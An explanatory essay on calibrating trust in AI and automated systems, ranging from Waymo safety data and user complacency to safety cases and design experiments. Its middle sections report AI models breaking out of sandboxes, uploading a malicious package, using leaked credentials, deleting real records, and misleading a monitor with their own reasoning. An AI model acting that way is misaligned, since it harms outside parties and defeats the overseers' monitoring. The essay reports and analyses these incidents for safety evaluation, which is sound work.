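Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The company reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to its figures, they had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes compared with an expected 58. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes involving any injury.

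The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but RAND's figure applies only to miles driven without a death, and Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. The results for injuries are much more certain because there were enough crashes to compare.

Waymo adjusted the human figures for where its taxis drive and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, but it could not adjust for the time of day. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury crashes are still roughly 74 percent lower. The human figures include drunk and tired drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with careful drivers. None of its cities gets much snow, and the human figures exclude freeways. Crash counts also miss some kinds of harm, such as a stopped taxi delaying an ambulance.

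In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes in federal reports that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human one.

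This check isn't completely independent. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, and Waymo's website quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". But federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the places where the taxis operate.

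A passenger could not have discovered from their own rides that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Suppose a customer has taken 500 five-mile trips. The chance that all 500 passed without an injury crash is 99.8 percent at Waymo's crash rate and 99.1 percent at the human rate. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so the customer's trips are almost no evidence that Waymo is the safer driver.

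Many opinion polls have found falling support for self-driving cars and growing hostility to them. If people fear a taxi service that is safer than the drivers around it, they feel less safe than the measured risk warrants, which is the opposite of the mistake we worry Ruth is making. Self-driving cars are new, widely discussed and outside the passenger's control, all of which make people exaggerate risks.

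But some of the fear may be reasonable. People who say they distrust self-driving cars may be thinking of Tesla's "Autopilot" or of companies other than Waymo. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for those companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Its president also said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. One company's good record with taxis in a few cities is weak evidence that other companies' cars are safe.

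### How success makes people less watchful

A good record also makes people less inclined to check. Each time Ruth looks up an answer and finds it was right, looking up the next one seems less worthwhile. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes five minutes, she will spend about 83 hours checking for every mistake she finds.

Psychologists call it *complacency* when people monitor a machine less closely than its reliability warrants. IIHS describes a version of this among drivers of partially automated cars, which steer and brake but need an alert driver. Supervising these cars is monotonous, so drivers' attention drifts, and many trust the technology too much. The testers who refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more approval prompts may also have become complacent.

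Users' complacency can cancel out an improvement in an AI system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes one serious error in every 100 answers and its users catch 90 percent of these errors. They miss one error per 1,000 answers. The company then reduces serious errors to one in every 500 answers, but users relax and catch only 40 percent. They now miss 1.2 errors per 1,000 answers, so the more accurate chatbot does slightly more harm.

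Relaxed users also make a system's record look better than it is. As Ruth checks fewer answers, she notices a smaller share of the failures, so each month without a noticed failure is weaker evidence of safety than the last. She will probably feel that the evidence is getting stronger, because the number of such months keeps growing.

People don't always stop relying on a system after a serious failure. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure.

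### When an error happens and how bad it is

Freel and colleagues tested how the timing and severity of a mistake affect trust. They asked 364 people to work with an AI that labelled images as harmful or harmless. Some played military operators looking for security threats, and others played social media moderators protecting children. Everyone saw 14 images. In most groups, the AI raised one false alarm, either serious or minor, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The remaining groups saw no mistakes. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

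Average trust was 3.03 in the groups assigned to serious errors and 3.27 in those assigned to minor ones. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a serious error came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. A late, serious error clearly lowered trust only in the military setting, by about 0.85 points compared with no error. None of the corresponding differences in the social media setting was statistically significant.

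It makes sense to trust a system less after a serious error than after a minor one, since safety depends on how bad failures are. It is harder to justify letting the timing of an error affect trust. An AI that gets only the first of 14 images wrong is as accurate as one that gets only the last wrong. Recent results deserve extra weight if the system may have changed, but participants had no particular reason to think this one had.

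Freel and colleagues measured trust once, after a short session with an imaginary job. When they left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). Earlier studies of robots also had mixed results on timing. In one, serious errors damaged trust more when they came at the beginning.

Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect by arranging a system's outputs so that a session ends well. Ruth could also experience the effect without anyone planning it. One participant in the social media setting thought the AI was bad after it got the first image wrong, then found it "surprisingly really good" as correct answers followed. If the chatbot made a dangerous mistake about tablets in Ruth's first week, four months of good recipes might restore her trust in the same way, but they wouldn't show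 that the company had fixed the fault.

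## What evidence can establish that an AI system is safe?

Nobody can test the claim "Ruth's chatbot is safe" until someone says what it means. A testable version would name the use, the harm and the highest acceptable rate of harm. One example is "When adults ask this version of the chatbot about common prescription drugs, in English, fewer than one answer in 100,000 could cause serious injury." A tester could show that this is false. It doesn't cover Ruth's privacy or what the chatbot writes to someone in a crisis, which need separate claims.

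Testers can measure how often a chatbot fails, but testing alone can't determine what failure rate is acceptable. The acceptable rate depends partly on what people would do without the chatbot, since some would ask a pharmacist and others would guess.

It helps to choose a safety test's limit before seeing the results. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic's tests of biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.2. In one exercise, no plan people produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model was below its threshold for the more serious category of risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it.

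### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Capability tests* measure what a model can do. If an agent can't break into a bank's computers, we don't need to know whether it would. But this reassurance becomes harder to get as models improve. METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and found them too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based on several kinds of evidence, METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success.

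Once a model is capable of causing harm, testers also need to know how it tends to behave. In November 2026, Anthropic published tests of whether its models stay within bounds when they work in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. The testers deliberately weakened the sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

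This is a large difference, but a user could easily miss it. Users mostly see whether the job gets done, and an agent that uses a password without permission may finish sooner. Suppose a user runs one job like those in the test and notices nothing wrong. That result would be 1.6 times as likely with Mythos 5.2 as with Mythos 5 if the user could see every breach, but only 1.02 times as likely if the user noticed one breach in 20.

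Users can notice other improvements. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than earlier ones, and that the models cost less and write up to 30 percent faster than the previous versions. A customer might reasonably prefer the new models for these reasons, but none of these improvements is evidence about the sandbox.

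Some users may even welcome a change that makes a model less safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the tests Anthropic ran before release, reports that the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison. It also refused malicious requests least often. Honest customers would notice only that it was more helpful. (Anthropic ran this test without the extra safeguards it uses in its products.)

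The 3.1 percent rate was measured in Anthropic's scenarios, so it doesn't mean that the model goes out of bounds in 3 percent of ordinary jobs. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic hasn't reported how much this changes Mythos 5.2's behavior.

### When the test setting is wrong

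In September 2026 Anthropic analysed four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. Each was told it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the tests had misconfigured them, so the models could reach the real internet.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target with a similar name, downloaded the real company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

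In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on those statements. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

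Anthropic had found no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), said that Mythos 5's level of misbehaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The tests missed the problem partly because Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

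A model can act outside a test exercise even when the test is configured as intended. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own security tests, as it usually did then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

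Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack and its normal safeguards are on. That seems plausible for Ruth's questions about tablets. It is less reassuring for agents working alone on difficult jobs, because the follow-up tests also found reckless behaviour in ordinary programming tasks.

### Trying to make a model fail

Those follow-up tests were *adversarial*, meaning the tester tries to make the system fail. Another AI invented situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one set, the model faced a security exercise with no permitted solution. In another, it had a job it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

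| Model | Did something severely harmful in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A buyer would choose Mythos 5.1 based on the right-hand column alone but Sonnet 5 based on the middle column alone. Even for one model and one kind of behaviour, the rate depends on the test. Mythos 5 tried to leave the sandbox in 59 percent of these runs but went outside it in 39 percent of the scenarios that Anthropic reported in November.

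One confirmed failure in an adversarial test proves that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often it happens in normal use, because the tester was trying to cause it. Anthropic warns that the failure rates it reports from such tests are probably higher than a fixed set of tests would give, and that it doesn't know how often people put its models in similar situations. If adversarial testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, time and access. A week of failed attempts by experts who know the system well is much better evidence than an afternoon of failed attempts by people who don't know it.

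### Looking inside the model and watching it at work

Tests of behaviour can miss a model's reasons for behaving well, so researchers also study the activity inside models to find out what a model represents while it writes. In the Mythos 5 incident, they found weak evidence that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, which gave Anthropic another reason to doubt what the model had written. But the evidence was weak even though the researchers knew which incident to examine, and finding nothing suspicious inside a model would be a poor guarantee that nothing is there.

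Monitoring after release covers real users doing real jobs, but people are already exposed to any problems it finds, and the monitor can be wrong too. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions. It flagged about 50 percent after researchers removed the model's reasoning, which had misled the monitor as well as the model by repeatedly asserting that everything was simulated.

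Anthropic also tested the automatic check that Claude Code now uses by default on the records of three of these incidents. The check would have blocked 66, 55 and 7 percent of the models' actions. A check can block a low percentage and still work, because many actions in an attack are harmless by themselves and blocking a few may be enough to stop it. But Anthropic thinks the check would have failed to stop most of what happened in the third incident, which looked unusually like a normal exercise.

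Incident records show what has gone wrong, if someone finds it. A company that has never searched for incidents can truthfully say that it knows of none. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three of the four incidents. That search missed a set of tests with internet access, which the company noticed only while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This makes it much less likely that Anthropic overlooked a similar case, though the result depends on how well Claude can recognise one.

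### Safety cases

No single kind of evidence is enough, and even many test results don't establish safety without an argument for why they add up to it. A *safety case* is meant to provide that argument. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each, with reasons why that evidence is good enough.

Safety cases come from industries in which a failure can kill many people. After the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster killed 167 people in the North Sea in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators produce safety cases, and British regulations of 1992 required them. Operators had to identify the dangers on their own platforms and explain how they had controlled them, rather than rely on having followed a list of rules. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that the method has since spread to healthcare, high-rise buildings and cars that use machine learning.

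Researchers have been adapting safety cases to the most advanced AI models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists the four parts of a safety case as the objective, the argument, the evidence and the scope. The objective has to be an outcome, which here means that the system is safe enough. Claims about the process ("We tested the chatbot with the latest methods") or the product ("the design meets the standard") may belong in the evidence, but they can't replace that conclusion. The scope specifies the conditions under which the conclusion holds.

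Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this form. Its section on misalignment (behaviour or goals that conflict with what the developer intended) makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and another is that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. A third rests partly on Anthropic's experience with its earlier models, which is weaker evidence if the new ones differ from them. The report also lists ways its conclusions might be wrong.

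After the security incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain. This seems sensible, because an argument can look sound at every step and still leave out a danger that nobody thought of.

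Safety cases can also persuade the people who write them. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the case already assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had been flying for 30 years. They treated the work as documenting what everyone already knew, and missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft.

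### A small safety case about deleted photographs

Suppose Ruth wants an AI agent to sort 12,000 family photographs on her laptop. It must not delete any without her permission. The company claims that "when this version of the agent sorts photographs on a home computer, it permanently destroys a file without the user's permission in fewer than one session in 10,000."

By the rule of three, testing this directly would take about 30,000 sessions without a loss. The company can save work by dividing the claim into parts, because a photograph is lost only if three things happen: the agent tries to delete it without permission, a separate program that checks deletions allows the attempt, and the backup then fails.

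| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries an unauthorised deletion in at most 1 session in 100 | Trial sessions on copies of real photo collections | The trial folders were tidier than Ruth's, or the company has since changed the model |
| The check misses at most 1 attempt in 50 | Testers send it unauthorised deletions, some of them disguised | The agent replaces a photo with an empty file, which the check doesn't count as a deletion |
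| The backup fails for at most 1 deleted file in 20 | Testers delete files and try to restore them | The backup disk filled up in March and nobody noticed |

If the three failures are independent, the chance of losing a photograph is

1/100 × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

This is ten times better than the company needs. The tests are also much cheaper. About 300 clean trials would support the first claim, 150 the second and 60 the third, each with 95 percent confidence. (Confidence that all three are true is lower, but at least 85 percent.)

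The weak point is the word "independent". Suppose the agent tries to delete photographs mainly when it mistakes them for temporary copies. It labels them "temporary", the check accepts that label half the time, and the backup program skips half of all temporary files. The chance of a loss is then

1/100 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/400

That is 25 times the limit, yet all three tests could have gone well if the testers had used ordinary photographs. The figures are invented, but Anthropic's monitor failed in a similar way when it accepted the model's mistaken description of its surroundings. A reviewer should therefore look for conditions that could make several protections fail together, and test the system under those conditions.

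The company must also decide what counts as permission. If the agent asks "Remove duplicates?", Ruth may click yes expecting to lose five blurred pictures of a dog when the agent plans to delete 2,000 files. Because she gave permission, the loss wouldn't count against the company's claim. People often approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, so the case needs a further claim that users understand what they approve. An agent can also be wrong about what it is allowed to do. When Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records, it had assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it almost never questioned this. In replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

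Permission checks also fail, and Anthropic reports that its monitoring caught rare cases of a model working around the broken ones. The safest arrangement for Ruth may be to give the agent a copy of the photographs and no access to the originals. The company would then have far less to prove about the agent's behaviour, but it would still have to show that the agent could not access the originals.

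A safety case can also rest on a protection that isn't switched on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had overlooked the gap for eleven months. Tests of how well the filters worked could not have revealed the gap, so someone had to check that they were running.

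### Who checks the argument?

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product, so outside review helps to find mistakes. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. A developer's safety argument can also rely on people's impressions of a system. Part of the report's evidence was a survey of how people used the company's models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

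An independent review is limited by the evidence the reviewer can see. For a preliminary assessment of how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also run a few of its own tests over ten business days. For Mythos 5.2, METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Readers need to know these terms to judge how independent the review was, though the terms don't make the findings wrong.

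METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because AI may gain new abilities faster than people can test them, and Anthropic treats a large enough acceleration as an early warning. In August, the company told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of this assessment described a factor above 2 as plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

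METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But the review finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, which someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

Most of the evidence behind METR's broader findings remains secret. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since faster competitors could make everyone less safe. The agreement also let METR disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it, so outsiders know roughly how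 important the missing evidence is. They still can't check METR's reasoning, and have to decide how far to trust METR.

Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August report and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with an acknowledgement of a conflict of interest. Such a review might catch omissions that a person would need weeks to find, but it isn't independent, because the report was partly about whether Mythos 5 could be trusted.

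### What three state laws require

So far, companies have released much of this evidence voluntarily. Three American states now require large developers of advanced AI to publish or report some of it. The trade publication The Paypers describes the main duties in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the law firm Morrison Foerster covers the Illinois audits in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

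| Law | In effect from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the penalty for a first violation can be up to $1 million. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits of these companies.

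None of the duties in the table depends on how users feel about a product. But a safety framework mostly describes what a company intends to do. An auditor could confirm that the company followed its framework without showing that the framework was good enough. Incident reports provide evidence about outcomes, but only for incidents that somebody detects.

The laws also focus on disasters. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave dangerous advice about medication to one household at a time could harm far more than 50 people over a year without any single incident reaching that threshold.

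## Can design bring users' trust into line with reliability?

Suppose a laboratory has tested Ruth's chatbot thoroughly and published the results. Those results will protect her only if they change what she does. Designers have tried several ways to help users like her, and each could affect three things. Ruth might say she trusts the chatbot less (stated trust), follow its advice less often (reliance), or get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which would let her avoid the mistakes and keep the good advice. A design can change one of these without changing the others, and few experiments measure all three.

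### Showing how confident the system is

A confidence display gives users a cue that varies from answer to answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested one on 184 people with 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle on their own, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change theirs. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 10 of the puzzles. The label was informative on eight puzzles, where it showed high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and showed medium confidence on the other five.

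People's final answers were 20 percentage points more accurate than their first ones when the labels were informative, and 2 points more accurate when the labels were misleading. In both cases, people tended to follow confident advice and ignore hesitant advice. When the AI gave the right answer hesitantly, people who had started with a wrong answer kept it much more often than they switched.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people partly sensed when the labels were misleading, because they rated the AI slightly more useful when the labels were informative (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). But people also rated confident advice much more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 compared with 1.87), so the small difference could be because more of the informative labels said "high".

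The study shows that a display can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only as well as the labels distinguish them. A company that shows Ruth a confidence label therefore has to verify the label as well as the answers. The size of the benefit is less certain, because informative and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles and nobody saw the advice without a label, so some of the 20 points came from the advice itself. The study also didn't measure stated trust.

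### Telling people about a system's limits

A company can also describe a system's weaknesses before people use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 people in the UK each rated an AI's predictions about 15 photographs of skin lesions. Five groups received different introductions. One saw no examples. Another saw a confident prediction and an unconfident one, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction for the same lesion.

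People who learned about this weakness trusted individual predictions slightly more than those who saw no examples (about 73 out of 100, compared with 67). Frankness may have made the system seem more trustworthy, but the experiment didn't test this. On a questionnaire about the whole system, the groups did not differ detectably after the researchers adjusted for factors such as people's general willingness to trust AI.

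Each participant also saw one of five sets of photographs, and the AI's accuracy varied between sets. Which set people saw explained about 6 percent of the variation in their trust in individual predictions, but about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance. The second figure is weak evidence that people noticed how well the AI was doing, although the researchers interpret it that way. If everyone's trust had been 70 percent for every set, the gap would still have differed between a set with 60 percent accuracy and one with 80 percent.

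The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This isn't surprising, since participants never learned which predictions were correct. Nobody had to act on a prediction, so the study did not measure reliance. It also can't show whether people trusted correct predictions more than incorrect ones, because it compared their trust with the AI's performance on a whole set.

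### Tying claims to evidence

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that makes an AI's answers easier to check. It splits each answer into separate claims, matches them to claims and evidence in the source documents, and marks those that have no support. It also shows what the answer left out.

Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source citations for another. In each task they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI draft about research papers on Mars missions. They rated their trust in the language model lower with PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than with ordinary citations (4.22), but they relied on its drafts about equally. On a reliance scale where 1 means a person changed nothing, they scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily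 be chance.

Lack of time probably explains part of this. One participant reported relying on the AI more and checking less because the session was short. Others complained that PaperTrail was slow or cluttered, and participants rated it less usable than the ordinary interface. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly argues that even people with little trust in a model may accept its output unchecked when a task demands more time and thought than they can give.

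The measure of reliance is also crude. Someone who checked every claim and found them all correct would leave the draft alone and score 1. Replacing true sentences with false ones would make a person seem suitably cautious. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count how many of the AI's errors people caught, so PaperTrail may have helped people find errors or only made them uneasy.

### Making people think first

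A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to reason about it. The idea came from fields such as medicine and aviation. Designers of AI tools may ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the system's, or to consider why its advice might be wrong.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported an experiment in which forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations did. They also found a tradeoff between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose the design users preferred might therefore reject the one that protected them best.

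The forcing functions were most helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may help less with those most inclined to accept an answer without thought. Later experiments also suggest limits. PaperTrail, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues regard as a kind of forcing function, lowered trust and usability without detectably changing reliance. In Fregosi and colleagues' experiment, everyone had to answer before seeing the AI's advice, but misplaced confidence still led some to abandon right answers for wrong ones.

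Thinking harder also helps only if the person has relevant information. Ruth could spend ten minutes wondering whether two drugs interact and still not know. The verification button that Maggie Liao and Sundar tested is more promising for her, because it gives her evidence as well as making her pause. The two-sided arguments that Palod and colleagues tested might help for a similar reason.

### Why less trust isn't the same as better trust

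Suppose the chatbot gives Ruth 100 pieces of advice, and 90 are right. She follows 90 percent of the right advice and 80 percent of the wrong advice. A stern warning then makes her more suspicious of everything, and she follows only 60 percent of the right advice and 50 percent of the wrong advice.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows | 81 | 54 |
| Wrong advice she follows | 8 | 5 |

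The warning stops Ruth from following three pieces of wrong advice, but it also makes her ignore 27 pieces of right advice. It doesn't make her better at telling which advice is wrong. The warning is worthwhile only if following a piece of wrong advice does more than nine times as much harm as ignoring a piece of right advice. That may well be true of drug interactions, so there are good reasons to make people more cautious about dangerous subjects. With recipes, the warning would mostly lead to worse meals.

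Even the average match between trust and reliability improves only if people trusted the system too much to begin with.

### Checking without distrust

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day. How much they trusted chatbots had almost no correlation with how often they said they double-checked before acting (0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17). About 37 percent agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, and 67 percent agreed that they double-checked them. One respondent reported usually trusting the chatbot after giving it all the necessary data, but always checking the response. These results do not support the common assumption among designers that people check a system because they distrust it and will stop once they trust it.

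Pyae compares this kind of checking to proofreading, which careful writers do for every letter, including the ones they feel good about. Many respondents had similar rules for chatbots. Sixty-eight percent said they always verified facts and 52 percent said they always verified numbers, but only 37 percent said the same of creative ideas.

The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and people may exaggerate how often they check. Most respondents were students, and many studied computing or engineering. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same response to every item, the correlation moved to −0.12, which is still compatible with either no relationship or a modest one. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, more trusting people did check less. So trust probably reduces checking for some people, but not necessarily for everyone.

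Ruth can therefore adopt a rule without first changing how she feels. She might check every answer about medicines in the leaflet or with the pharmacist, and not check recipes. The rule would still apply after four pleasant months, when she would feel less need to check. Test results for each topic, like those her daughter saw, could help her choose the rule. The chatbot could also help by linking to the leaflet. In Pyae's survey, people most often asked for sources when they said what would give them more confidence in an answer.

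### Does proof of reliability change what people do?

If verified reliability is good evidence, telling people about it ought to affect their trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested this with an imaginary robo-advisor, a program that invests people's money. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. For example, it might prove that the program never recommends a risky portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk. If the property doesn't hold, the method can produce an input for which it fails.

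The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could invest any part of it through an online bank. One group read about a program called FinBot, with no information about its quality. A second group read that FinBot had a certificate from TÜV, an inspection organisation that Germans know for checking cars, and a third read that it had a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. A fourth group got a certified human adviser instead.

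| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment | Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 | 2.95 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| FinBot, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.30 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.25 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof had a detectable effect on trust in FinBot. The differences in investment were not statistically significant either (p = 0.54), though Tausch and colleagues see a hint of an effect on behaviour in the higher median for the verified version, and suggest that a seal might influence people without their noticing. People with the verified program invested on average about €4,300 more than those without information, with a margin of error of roughly €7,600 either way, so the result is compatible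 with both a useful effect and no effect.

The proof did make participants feel that they understood FinBot better. Tausch and colleagues welcome this as a clearer mental model, but the questionnaire measured only how well participants thought they understood the program. The participants had read a few sentences saying that a proof existed, which would explain little about how FinBot invests.

News about results affected trust far more than the proof did, which had barely any effect. The researchers told half the participants that their investment had gained 10 percent a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3 percent a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, although everyone also read that market conditions had contributed to the outcome. If sound advisers make a gain in 80 percent of five-year periods and poor ones in 70 percent,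 a gain is only weak evidence that the adviser is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 1.14.

Participants may have had good reasons to ignore the proof, though. A guarantee that FinBot respects a client's attitude to risk doesn't mean its investments will make money. They also had no real money at stake, and the materials explained formal verification only briefly. Every version of FinBot was only a description, with no actual performance to measure, so the experiment can't show whether seals help people tell good advisers from bad ones.

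Research on other seals is mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite two studies in which labels had no effect on trust, one of them about AI certificates, and another in which seals on shopping websites raised trust. They also cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that certified a website's business and security practices. Shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good, so a seal can lead people to trust something it does not certify.

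### Trust that people have reason to place

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), argues that raising trust is the wrong aim. Trust is valuable to people only if they place it in the trustworthy. Misplaced trust helps those who want to deceive them, as it helped the fraudster Bernard Madoff. In a talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim."

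O'Neill distinguishes attitudes from judgements. A poll may find that 18 percent of people trust journalists to tell the truth, but respondents may still have good reason to believe a particular journalist about a particular story. Attitudes can persist whatever the evidence, so they don't show who deserves trust. She mocks the advertiser's claim that 50,000 people who eat a biscuit can't be wrong, replying that they "jolly well can". Likewise, a chatbot may not deserve trust even if it has millions of contented users.

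To judge trustworthiness, people need evidence about honesty, reliability, competence and motives, in a form they can assess. O'Neill thinks that many systems of accountability don't provide this. Patients sign consent forms that they can't understand, which may protect the hospital from lawsuits but gives them no basis for trusting the doctor. Simplified evidence can also mislead. A league table that counts exam passes is easy to read, but it gives passes in easy and hard subjects the same weight.

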